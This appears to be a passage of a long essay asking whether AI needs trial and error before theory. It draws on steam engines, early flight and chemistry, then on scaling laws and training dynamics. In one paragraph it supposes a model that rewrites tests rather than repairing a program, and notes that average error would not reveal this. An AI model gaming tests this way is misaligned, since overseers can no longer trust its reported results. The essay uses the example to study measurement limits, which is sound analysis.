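According to the same essay, the main obstacle to this is probably competition. A company that waits until it understands its model may lose customers and investors to one that does not wait. In his note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak complains that Anthropic's 2023 statement left this out. Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to speed up, and he wanted an extended argument that they would resist.

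Anthropic did resist at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to release Claude models once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. *What could be more topical on the EAF* later accused Anthropic's leaders of giving investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then releasing models that Anthropic itself described as advancing it. Anthropic also has a policy that requires more safeguards as models reach certain levels of capability, and says the policy is designed to evolve with its understanding of the risks. One critic said the February 2026 revision broke promises that people had based important decisions on.

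Releasing models in order to learn from them can also intensify competition. Mowshowitz describes the release of ChatGPT as a starting gun because it brought a lot of money and attention to language models. So one company's small step can cause others to take larger ones. He thinks OpenAI releases its models mainly for business reasons, and that it is nearly a coincidence that releasing them is currently also better for safety.

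Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Elon Musk also backed the call to slow down, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public less than it seems, since OpenAI's long-running model misbehaved before any public release.

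Amodei admits that a company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone, which also suggests that the company thinks it can do little alone.

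Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not want to rely on the companies at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. But he does not think the race is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. A rule that binds every company removes much of the advantage of ignoring it. Amodei also wants such rules now, and says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

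Rules in one country don't end the competition between countries. President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei wants the United States to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. He argues that a secure American lead would give companies room to work more carefully, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. A lead might do that, but blocking sales would also confirm Global Times's suspicion and make the international coordination he hopes for harder to achieve.

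Amodei opposes a pause partly because of competition, but also because he thinks AI has great benefits and can be built safely. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every country and company joined. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be, or of how he would find out if he were wrong.

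## What steam engines, aeroplanes and chemistry show

LeCun and Dijkgraaf rely on steam engines, aeroplanes and alchemy as precedents for AI, and even Yudkowsky and Soares accept that trial and error usually comes before science. In accounts by historians of science, it is often harder to say whether theory or practice came first in these cases.

### The steam engine before Carnot

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, put up his first successful engine near Dudley Castle in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine*, he had spent about fourteen years developing the engine. A boiler filled a cylinder with steam. A spray of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a near vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. The engine made 12 strokes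 a minute and raised 10 gallons of water from a depth of 153 feet at each stroke, or about 5.5 horsepower.

In *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, the historian of science Floris Cohen (2009) starts the story of the steam engine a century before Newcomen, whereas accounts that put practice before theory usually date the theory to Carnot's book of 1824. Galileo learned from craftsmen that a suction pump cannot lift water more than about 10 metres. His followers filled tubes with mercury and concluded that the weight of the air holds up the column, and that the space above it is empty. Otto von Guericke then showed how hard the atmosphere can push. Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would create a vacuum with gunpowder, and his assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam. Papin wanted to light the fire under the cylinder, which did not work in practice.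 Newcomen used a separate boiler, a valve to let out air, and other valves that worked automatically.

Cohen argues that nobody could have stumbled on such an engine. Before the seventeenth century, the idea of empty space went against common sense, so nobody had a reason to put a boiler, a cylinder and a piston together in this way. He contrasts the engine with the late medieval organ, whose builders could use overtones more than a century before anyone identified them, by cutting pipes and listening. Cohen concludes that modern science was necessary for the steam engine, but not sufficient.

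Cohen's argument for "necessary" is weaker than the rest, because it depends largely on his being unable to imagine how else it could have happened. Historians also disagree about whether Newcomen knew of Papin's design. But Cohen shows that the steam engine is a poor example of a machine without a theory. Newcomen worked with the background theory of his time but lacked a local theory of how much work an engine could get from its coal.

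Cohen's article also weakens the case for letting theory lead. He surveyed about a dozen crafts that seventeenth-century mathematicians tried to improve, including windmills, river control, gunnery and finding longitude at sea. By the end of the century, no craftsman had seen a reason to change his methods. Cohen thinks the main obstacle was that the mathematicians underestimated how messy the real world is. Effects they left out of their models often mattered as much as those they included.

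### Tinkering, Smeaton and Watt

Operators of Newcomen's engines improved them bit by bit for half a century after 1712. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that coal use fell from 45 to 30 pounds per horsepower-hour over that time. Between 1769 and 1772, the engineer John Smeaton cut it to 17.6 pounds, a larger percentage reduction in about three years than the operators had achieved in fifty.

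Smeaton had begun by examining fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769. The best did more than twice as much work per bushel of coal as the worst, according to *A treatise on the cornish pumping engine (Appendix G)*. Good practice had evidently not spread, although all the owners had an interest in saving fuel. He then built an experimental engine at his home near Leeds and made 130 tests on it, according to the Institution of Civil Engineers' *Smeaton vs Watt race to improve the steam engine*. He changed one factor at a time, such as the load on the piston, the timing of the valves, the shape of the water nozzle or the type of coal. This is exploratory experimentation in Steinle's sense, and it worked much better than keeping whatever seemed to help.

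The figures below, most of them from the same treatise, show how far each method got.

| Engine | Water raised one foot by a bushel of coal |
|---|---|
| Fifteen Newcomen engines near Newcastle, 1769 (average) | 5.6 million pounds |
| Two Newcomen engines at Poldice mine in Cornwall, 1778 | 7.0 million pounds |
| Newcomen engine with Smeaton's improvements | about 10 million pounds |
| Watt's engine at Cornish mines | 24 to 32 million pounds |

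The treatise credits Smeaton with a gain of 40 or 50 per cent, while Cohen says he doubled the engine's performance. Both can be roughly right, since the treatise compares his engine with the good ones at Poldice. His engine performed about 1.8 times as well as the Newcastle average.

James Watt got further by measuring how much steam an engine used. In 1763 the University of Glasgow gave him a model of Newcomen's engine to repair. *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency* (Baracca, 2023) describes how he found that each stroke took about four times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. The excess condensed on walls that the cold spray had just cooled. The model was a fifth of full size, so it had five times as much wall for each unit of volume. It therefore wasted proportionally more steam than the large engines used in mines, which made the waste easier to notice.

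Watt saw that the cylinder had to stay hot to avoid wasting steam, but had to cool to condense it. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, and he patented this separate condenser in 1769. He had some theory to work with, since he discussed his measurements with Joseph Black, who had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs as it boils without getting hotter. Smeaton could find the best version of Newcomen's design by testing, but his tests gave him little reason to question the design itself.

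Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged customers according to the fuel they saved, so both sides had a reason to measure the savings carefully. The engines at Poldice served as the standard for comparison. Baracca estimates that Watt's engines eventually used 75% less fuel than equivalent Newcomen engines.

Builders still often could not tell which ideas would work together. Jonathan Hornblower passed the steam through two cylinders in turn, but according to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), his engine was no more efficient than Watt's. A generation later, Arthur Woolf combined the two cylinders with steam at much higher pressure, and his engine was more efficient. He had no general theory to explain why the pressure made the difference.

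### Carnot and the limit on every engine

Sadi Carnot, a young French army engineer, complained in 1824 that people still understood very little of the theory of steam engines. Attempts to improve the engines, he wrote, were "still directed almost by chance". He wanted to know whether there was a limit to the work one could get from heat, and whether another fluid, such as air, might do better than steam.

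His answer was that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works. The proof starts from an ideal engine that can run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold side to the hot side. Suppose someone had a better engine that got more work from the same heat. It could drive the ideal engine in reverse, which would return all the heat to where it came from, and there would be work left over. The pair would then produce work from nothing for ever. Since Carnot took this to be impossible, no engine can be better than the reversible one, whatever fluid it uses. In its modern form, the limit is

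greatest possible efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, this comes to 1 − 313/373, or about 16%. If a bushel was 84 pounds of good coal, Watt's engines in the table turned roughly 3% of its heat into useful work. Smeaton and Watt had no way to calculate how much room for improvement was left. The formula also explains Woolf's success, because steam at higher pressure is hotter.

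Carnot reached this result from a false premise. In his published argument he treated heat as a fluid that does work by flowing from hot to cold, as water does by falling, with none of it lost. Around 1850, Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, accepted that an engine turns some of the heat into work. They kept Carnot's limit by adding a separate law. In Clausius's version, heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Robert Thurston's introduction to Carnot's *Reflections on the motive power of heat* notes that Carnot privately doubted the fluid theory. In unpublished notes he estimated how much work a unit of heat is worth, to within about 12% of the modern value.

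In *Technology Science Culture*, Drucker counts seventy-five years between Watt's engine and the theory of Clausius and Kelvin. The gap from Newcomen's earlier engine was nearly 140 years. These gaps support LeCun's order of events if "theory" means thermodynamics.

Thermodynamics also grew out of work on machines other than steam engines. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, traces Sadi Carnot's method to his father Lazare, who published a general theory of machines in 1783. Lazare showed that machines lose power when their parts strike each other, so the best machine avoids all shocks and can run equally well in reverse. In Sadi's theory of heat engines, sudden differences in temperature took the place of shocks. Baracca goes back further, to Smeaton's experiments on waterwheels, which had shown that water does most work if it does not fall freely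 before reaching the wheel. So measured trials on one machine led to a general theory of machines, which then served as the model for a theory of heat engines. Norton calls it an "unanswerable historical question" whether Sadi would have found his theory without his father's.

Comparing engines to waterwheels also held back early engine builders. According to an essay from the University of Houston, most of them had worked with waterwheels, which led them to think about pressure and flow rather than heat. The same comparison helped Carnot understand heat once he asked a more general question.

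Baracca thinks technical invention came before science in the early Industrial Revolution, but the order reversed in the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel designed his engine by trying to reproduce Carnot's ideal cycle, but he still needed years of experiment and had to change the design.

### The Wright brothers and the theory of the wing

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began work on flight in 1899, physicists had known the equations of fluid flow for about half a century but could not solve them for a wing. Engineers used a formula with measured numbers in it:

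lift = k × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

The constant k gave the pressure of moving air on a flat plate. The Wrights used 0.005 for k, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, a value derived from wind figures in Smeaton's 1759 paper on mills. The lift coefficient depended on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and the Wrights took theirs from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

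The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out from measurements on their gliders that k, the air pressure coefficient in the lift equation, was closer to 0.0033 than to the accepted 0.005, which cut the predicted lift by a third. To explain the rest of the shortfall, they built a wind tunnel that autumn, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end. In a few weeks they tried up to two hundred small metal wings and measured several dozen systematically.

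Lilienthal's coefficients turned out to be fairly good for the wing he had tested, although people often say that the Wrights found the published tables to be wrong. The constant was wrong, but the Wrights had also applied the coefficients to wings with a different curve, and about half as long in proportion to their width. Without a theory of lift, they could not know how much these differences mattered. According to Ludwig Prandtl's wing theory, completed around 1918, the difference in proportions alone would have reduced the lift by about a fifth.

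The Wright brothers' 1902 glider, based on their wind tunnel data, made several hundred flights, and they flew with an engine on 17 December 1903. By then they were calculating results in advance. They treated a propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and used their own tables to calculate its thrust, which was close to the measured value.

Mathematicians were developing the theory of lift in the same years. In 1902 Martin Kutta, who had taken an interest in Lilienthal's gliders, calculated the lift on a curved plate, and Nikolai Zhukovsky found the general rule in 1906. For each metre of wing,

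lift = air density × speed × circulation

where circulation measures how strongly the air flows round the wing, in addition to flowing past it. In 1904 Prandtl explained why earlier theory had absurdly predicted no drag at all. Friction matters in a thin layer of air next to the surface, the boundary layer, and if this layer comes away from the wing, drag rises and lift falls. The Wrights used none of this. So LeCun is right that the aeroplane did not come from the theory of aerodynamics. But the theory was not a response to the aeroplane either, since Kutta's work came before the first powered flight and started from a glider.

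### Whether the Wrights solved control first

A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* said that people use a revisionist version of the Wright brothers' story to argue for alignment research. In that version, other inventors put engines into their machines and crashed, while the Wrights first learned to steer. The argument is that AI developers should likewise solve control before they make systems more capable. According to the commenter, the brothers spent most of their effort on making better gliders, found that much of the received wisdom was wrong, collected their own data, and solved control quickly once they had a capable glider.

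The order of events partly supports each side. The Wrights did begin with control. In 1899 they flew a kite whose wings they could twist to make it roll, and in September 1901 Wilbur told engineers in Chicago that balance and steering were the main difficulty left. Within weeks, however, the brothers were testing wings again. They also discovered only by gliding that twisting the wings could swing the glider the wrong way, a fault they fixed in 1902 with a movable rudder. So they needed better gliders to finish the work on control, but they finished it before adding an engine.

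Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution flew an unmanned steam-powered model in 1896. He then built a large version with an excellent engine and gave it to a pilot who had never flown. It fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903. Its weak structure and troublesome launching device were probably more to blame than its steering, so the crashes are weak evidence about control. They are better evidence that a design that works at a small scale may fail at a large one.

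The Wrights' history therefore supports developing control and capability together, on machines whose failures people can usually survive. It doesn't support trying to solve control on paper first, or assuming that a good enough machine will be controllable.

Others in the discussion doubted the comparison itself. One replied that people had long understood flight in a way that they do not understand the brain or a language model. Another pointed out that AI companies can make much more progress without detailed understanding than the Wrights could, which seems to be the most important difference. When their glider produced a third of the expected lift, the Wrights had to find out why. AI developers have less need to measure, because a language model may improve with more data and computation even if nobody knows why.

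### Alchemy and chemistry

Dijkgraaf, in Quanta Magazine, calls alchemy useful to chemistry and "perhaps even necessary". The historians William Newman and Lawrence Principe have done the most to show that it was useful. They call the work of the seventeenth century "chymistry" because people at the time used "alchemy" and "chemistry" to mean much the same thing.

Medieval alchemists learned to make strong mineral acids, including nitric acid, which dissolves silver and leaves gold. In 1669 Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus while boiling down urine in the hope of making gold. Assayers had long tested precious metals by weighing a sample before and after removing the impurities, and alchemists used similar methods.

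Jan Baptist van Helmont, a Flemish physician, planted a 5-pound willow in 200 pounds of dried earth and gave it only water. After five years the tree weighed about 169 pounds and the earth had lost about two ounces. He concluded that the tree had formed from water. His measurements were good, but he had left out the air, from which a tree takes its carbon. He introduced the word "gas" and had even described the gas the tree was taking in, which burning charcoal also gives off.

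In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002), Newman and Principe study the notebooks of George Starkey, an alchemist who trained at Harvard and worked in London in the 1650s. Starkey wrote down what he expected, tested it, recorded failures and revised his plan. He was looking for the philosophers' stone, but he also taught laboratory methods to Robert Boyle, often called the first modern chemist. Newman and Principe conclude that chemists inherited much of their practice from alchemists.

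This is good evidence of continuity, but alchemy involved theory as well as practice. Alchemists believed that all metals consist of two principles, which they called mercury and sulphur, in different proportions. If that were true, it would be reasonable to try to change lead into gold by adjusting the proportions. This false theory directed much of their work for centuries. Starkey kept careful records but did not discover the error, because an experimenter who fails to make gold can always blame an impure ingredient or the wrong heat.

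Chemists already weighed their materials, and in the 1770s and 1780s Antoine Lavoisier included gases too, which British chemists had learned to collect in closed vessels. In his best-known experiment he heated mercury for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. The air shrank by 7 or 8 cubic inches, and a red powder formed on the mercury. He collected 45 grains of the powder and heated it more strongly. This produced 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which candles burned brilliantly, which he called oxygen. The missing 3.5 grains were about the weight of that much gas.

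Most chemists then believed that a burning body gives off a substance called phlogiston. Lavoisier's results showed that the body instead takes up part of the air. He and his colleagues renamed substances after what they contain, and in 1789 he listed the substances that nobody had yet broken down. Chemists could now check any proposed reaction by adding up the parts. His list included the heat fluid that later appeared in Carnot's book, so the new theory had mistakes too.

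Dijkgraaf's "perhaps even necessary" is harder to support. Ursula Klein, another historian of chemistry, emphasises the work of apothecaries and metalworkers, who made and separated substances for a living. In 1718 the French chemist Étienne-François Geoffroy published a table showing which substances displace others from their compounds, and Klein traces it largely to those trades. If she is right, chemistry needed long practical experience with materials but might have developed without the search for gold.

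### What a list of successes can prove

Even if a stage came before every science, it may not have been necessary for any of them. Astrology accompanied astronomy for most of its history, and Johannes Kepler cast horoscopes for a living, but few people would recommend starting a new science with astrology. To argue that a stage was necessary, one has to explain what it supplied and why nothing else could have supplied it. Cohen tries to explain this for the physics of the vacuum, but LeCun lists machines without explaining it for trial and error.

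The list is also a selected sample, because people remember the crafts that became sciences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 crafts became sciences after long trial and error, and that 2 of 4 fields that started from theory did. Then 10 of the 12 sciences, or 83%, began with trial and error, even though fields that started from theory succeeded half the time and the crafts only a tenth of the time. Someone who looked only at the 12 sciences would wrongly conclude that trial and error is the better way to start.

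Many crafts, both good and bad, have lasted for centuries without becoming sciences. For about two thousand years doctors bled patients with all kinds of illness. They had plenty of experience and a theory of bodily fluids to explain it, but they rarely compared patients they bled with patients they did not. In the 1830s the French physician Pierre Louis counted cases of pneumonia and found that bleeding did much less good than doctors believed. Organ builders, by contrast, did excellent work without a theory, and Cohen thinks the organist Andreas Werckmeister was right to ignore the mathematicians' advice on tuning.

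Steam, flight and chemistry differed from bloodletting in that people could check their work against measurements. Engine owners could see how much coal they burned, the Wrights could measure lift, and Lavoisier could weigh what went in and came out. Alchemists could weigh their materials too, but they had no way to measure whether they were getting closer to gold. AI developers can measure a system's performance but not what it will try to do, so in this respect alignment is more like the medicine of 1800 than the steam engine.

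The word "theory" also means different things in each case. For Newcomen it could mean the knowledge that air has weight, for the Wrights a formula with measured constants, for alchemists a false account of what metals consist of, and for Carnot a limit on every possible engine. Theory in the sense of background science came before both the steam engine and the aeroplane, but a general account of why the machine works came more than a century after Newcomen and within a few years of the Wrights. LeCun and his critics can therefore cite the same machine for opposite conclusions and both have their dates right. The date for chemistry is also uncertain, since Kuhn places its first paradigm in the time of Boyle and Boerhaave, long before Lavoisier.

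Kuhn's exceptions show which part of the early stage a field can avoid. Biochemistry arose when researchers applied the methods of chemistry to questions about living things, so they did not need to argue about what counts as an element or a pure substance. They still had to experiment, and luck still helped. In 1897 Eduard Buchner added sugar to yeast juice to preserve it, and saw the juice ferment although it contained no living cells. This founding result of biochemistry was an accident, but existing theory helped him interpret it. Borrowing from statistics and physics might similarly spare AI researchers some of the confusion Kuhn describes, but they would probably still need to experiment.

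Astronomy is a different kind of exception. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from centuries of records without building or changing anything. They could do this because the Sun and Moon already existed and their movements repeat. AI researchers could likewise observe the many networks already trained, without training a more capable one. But these networks behave much less regularly than the Sun and Moon, and companies replace them every few months.

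### The three readings of "necessary"

These cases cannot establish the strict reading, that no theory could form without the experimental stage. They show one route to each theory, and as Norton says of Carnot, nobody can find out what would have happened if people had taken another. They fit the weak claim well, since experiments on real things played a part in all three. Even Cohen's argument that theory came before the steam engine begins with craftsmen's experience of pumps.

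These cases give less support to the strong claim. People often noticed a problem on a large machine but solved it on a small one. Smeaton was disappointed with a full-size engine and did his 130 tests on an experimental one. The Wrights' glider performed worse than expected at Kitty Hawk, and they found the reason by testing wings a few inches long. Watt noticed and solved his problem on a model. A supporter of the strong claim could reply that Smeaton and the Wrights would not have known what to ask without the large machines. That is a reason to have some large machines to study, and AI researchers already have them.

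These histories are little help in judging the practical reading, that there is too little time to do without trial and error, because nobody building engines or gliders had to finish a theory before a deadline. They do suggest that theory took so long partly because few people were looking for it. Carnot seems to have concentrated on heat engines only from about 1821, and he had his theory three years later. He could draw on a century of engines and his father's work, so someone starting in 1712 might not have done it as quickly. His theory was also slow to spread. He had 600 copies of his book printed at his own expense, but more than twenty years passed before Clausius and Kelvin built on it.

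The historical reading, that fields usually go through a stage of trial and error, has the most support. Working practice came before a general theory in steam and chemistry, and before or alongside it in flight. The more recent cases of the reactor, the computer and the transistor fit this pattern much less well. If Baracca is right that science began to guide practice after about 1850, the older cases may reflect a period when there was little science to draw on.

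To settle the matter, historians would need a list of crafts compiled before anyone knew how those crafts would develop. The French *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert, begun in 1751, describes many trades and would serve well. Historians could follow each trade to the present and record whether anyone developed a theory that predicts its results, when, and whether the theory came from the trade or from another science. They would also need a list of devices that people proposed on theoretical grounds before anyone had built them, including those that never worked. Cohen's survey goes a small way towards this, because he chose crafts that mathematicians had tried to improve, whether or not they succeeded. Several of those attempts looked like failures in 1700 but had succeeded by 1800, so the result would also depend on the date at which historians counted the successes.

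A test of LeCun's claim that trial and error "almost always" comes first would have to fix the meaning of "theory" beforehand and cover technologies of the last hundred years too. If trial and error came first in most of those as well, the claim would have real support. If the order depended on whether a mature neighbouring science was available, how much mathematics and physics can already explain about neural networks would matter more for AI than the history of steam.

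## Whether experiments on neural networks are producing a theory

If trial and error is leading AI towards a science, parts of that science should be visible by now. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that they are. They expect a mathematical theory of how neural networks train, and propose calling it learning mechanics. Ordinary mechanics explains how forces move objects through space, and in training the slopes of the error act like forces that move the network's weights.

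They concede a good deal to Rahimi, writing that people still train neural networks with methods discovered largely by trial and error, that theory plays little role in daily practice, and that work on large models remains "more alchemy than science". They also tell the history of steam and flight much as LeCun does. Their admissions are better evidence than their optimism because they are theorists and some of the results they cite are their own.

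Their main reason for hope is that researchers can measure everything in a neural network. They know its design, its data and the rule that changes its weights. They can record every weight at every step, then repeat the training with one change. Few sciences have had such convenient material. A theory is still difficult because billions of weights affect one another, and nobody has a good mathematical description of the text or images the networks learn from.

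### Very small networks and infinitely wide ones

Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence: networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits in which large networks become simpler, empirical laws, theories of training settings, and behaviour that recurs in very different networks.

The simplest solvable case is a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Suppose the right answer is always s times the input. If both weights start out equal and tiny, and training takes very small steps, then with suitably scaled inputs their product u follows the rule

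growth of u = 2u × (s − u)

At first u barely changes because it is tiny, then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Doubling s roughly halves the wait before the rise. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and others solved larger networks of this kind, under simplifying assumptions, and found that they learn the patterns in their data one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also often learn simple rules before complicated ones.

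Other theorists study networks with infinitely wide layers, much as physicists treat a gas as an infinite number of particles. In 2018 they described training in this limit exactly. But a network's internal features hardly change in that limit as it trains, whereas real networks learn largely by developing new ones. Theorists had to scale down the network's output more strongly to get a limit in which features develop. Their first solution had left out the most important effect, as had seventeenth-century mathematicians when they tried to improve the crafts.

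The evidence from recurring behaviour is more recent. Image generators with quite different designs produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal representations also become more like those of vision models. This gives the strong claim some support, because people noticed the convergence only after several years of building larger models. However, Simon and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that the convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

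### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI found that the prediction error of language models falls along a smooth curve as people add parameters (another word for weights), data or computation. They had no theory that predicted the curve and found it by varying these quantities systematically, which is exploratory experimentation in Steinle's sense. From the curve they concluded that someone with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

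Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this advice was wrong. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow equally fast. Kaplan's group had reduced the step size on the same schedule however long a model trained, which made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Many of its models were also very small, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the smallest models follow a different trend from the larger ones. So in this case researchers did need fairly large systems to get the law right.

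Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in a formula:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the price of a limited model and of limited data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives

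L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The error is on a logarithmic scale, so a value of 1.94 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%.

Hoffmann and colleagues then built this model, called Chinchilla. An earlier model, Gopher, had used about as much computation but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task tested. Hoffmann and colleagues had used small models to choose a better design for a large one before anyone had built it. This is a modest example of what a science of AI would do, though it was only one test with two large models.

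### The correction and what came after it

Two years later Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. When they fitted the same formula again, they got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. For Chinchilla these constants give

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

The total has hardly changed, but the price of limited data is now less than half as large. This matters for anyone who uses the formula to design a model. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model means less text, and the error is lowest when

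α × (price of limited size) = β × (price of limited data)

With the published constants, the two sides are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, so its makers should have trained a smaller model on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. With the new constants, both sides are about 0.028, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter were about right. Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods also gave about 20.

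The original team had made two mistakes. They had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, a small change that matters because the number raised to that power is in the billions. One of the lead authors confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors of the fit instead of adding them up. The wrong constants still gave a reasonable total, so the total alone did not reveal the mistake.

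The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has held up fairly well, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds it robust. But the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives only the lowest training error for a fixed training budget. Companies often train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. The constants also depend on the kind of network. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) refits the formula for models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and arrives at 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data for the same computation.

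The formula predicts the error itself less well. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), it fits the original data well, but its predictions get worse as the gap in computation between the fitted models and the predicted ones grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that extrapolates better in most of its tests. Will Held and the Marin Community claim, in the title of a 2026 report listed in FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, to have scaling laws that extrapolate 300 times past the fit. If that holds up, it would be a considerable improvement, though it would still have come from careful fitting.

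The formula also cannot be right in some situations. As the amount of data approaches zero, the error it predicts grows without limit, but even an untrained network has a finite error. It also predicts that a larger network always does better, although a large network with little data may memorise its examples and do worse on new ones. Like the Wright brothers' lift equation, it can give wrong answers outside the conditions in which its constants were measured.

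A theory would explain where the exponents α and β come from. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, claim to have the first theory that predicts how error falls with data for modern language models. They measure how quickly the connection between two tokens weakens with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Presumably more training text lets a network detect weaker connections and therefore use more distant words. They calculate the exponent from these two measurements without fitting any parameters, and report a close match on a collection of simple stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Simon and colleagues hope for results of this kind, but say that nobody can yet predict exponents reliably across realistic settings.

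### What average error leaves out

Even a perfect scaling law would predict only average error. By the formula, Chinchilla's error was just 0.05 lower than Gopher's. Nobody could have calculated from this difference that Chinchilla would score 67.6% on a test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. On average, 73 experienced forecasters had expected a lower score than Chinchilla's from the best model of June 2023. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including formal logic and moral scenarios.

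Hoffmann and colleagues also had Chinchilla write 25,000 texts without a prompt, and scored how offensive they were from 0 to 1. The average was 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher. They concluded that offensive language is largely independent of prediction error. The result shows that a model can get better at prediction while its use of offensive language stays about the same, although using offensive language is not the same as pursuing a goal.

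A large change in a rare behaviour barely affects a model's average error. Suppose that at one token in a million, a model either repairs a program or starts to rewrite the tests. If its probability of making the honest choice falls from 99% to 1%, its error at that token rises by about 4.6, but its average error rises by only 0.0000046. That is thousands of times less than the difference between the old and new fits of the Chinchilla formula. Developers also train the model further with ratings and rewards, which changes how it acts, and the formula does not cover this training.

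### The edge of stability

Researchers know more about how training moves the weights than about what the finished weights do. One of the clearest results concerns the sharpness of the error, meaning how strongly it curves in its most curved direction. Near the bottom of a simple valley, the error is ½ × s × x², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness. The slope is then s × x, so after one step of training

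new x = (1 − step size × s) × old x

With a step size of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, every step multiplies x by −0.5, so the weight jumps to the other side of the valley but lands closer to the bottom. With a sharpness of 25, every step multiplies x by −1.5, and the weight lands further from the bottom each time. The change happens at a sharpness of 2 ÷ step size, which here is 20.

This textbook calculation suggests that training should fail if the sharpness reaches the border. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen, and others measured the sharpness of networks as they trained on all their data at every step. It rose until it reached the border, 2 ÷ step size, and then stayed near that value. Even so, the error kept falling in the long run. Cohen and his colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

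In 2022 Alex Damian and others explained why the weights do not keep swinging more and more widely. A real valley changes shape from place to place, and swinging between its walls also pushes the weights along it towards a flatter stretch. There the swings die down, and the sharpness can start to rise again. By 2025 Cohen and others could separate the path of the weights into a smooth part and an oscillation, and their predictions closely matched experiments.

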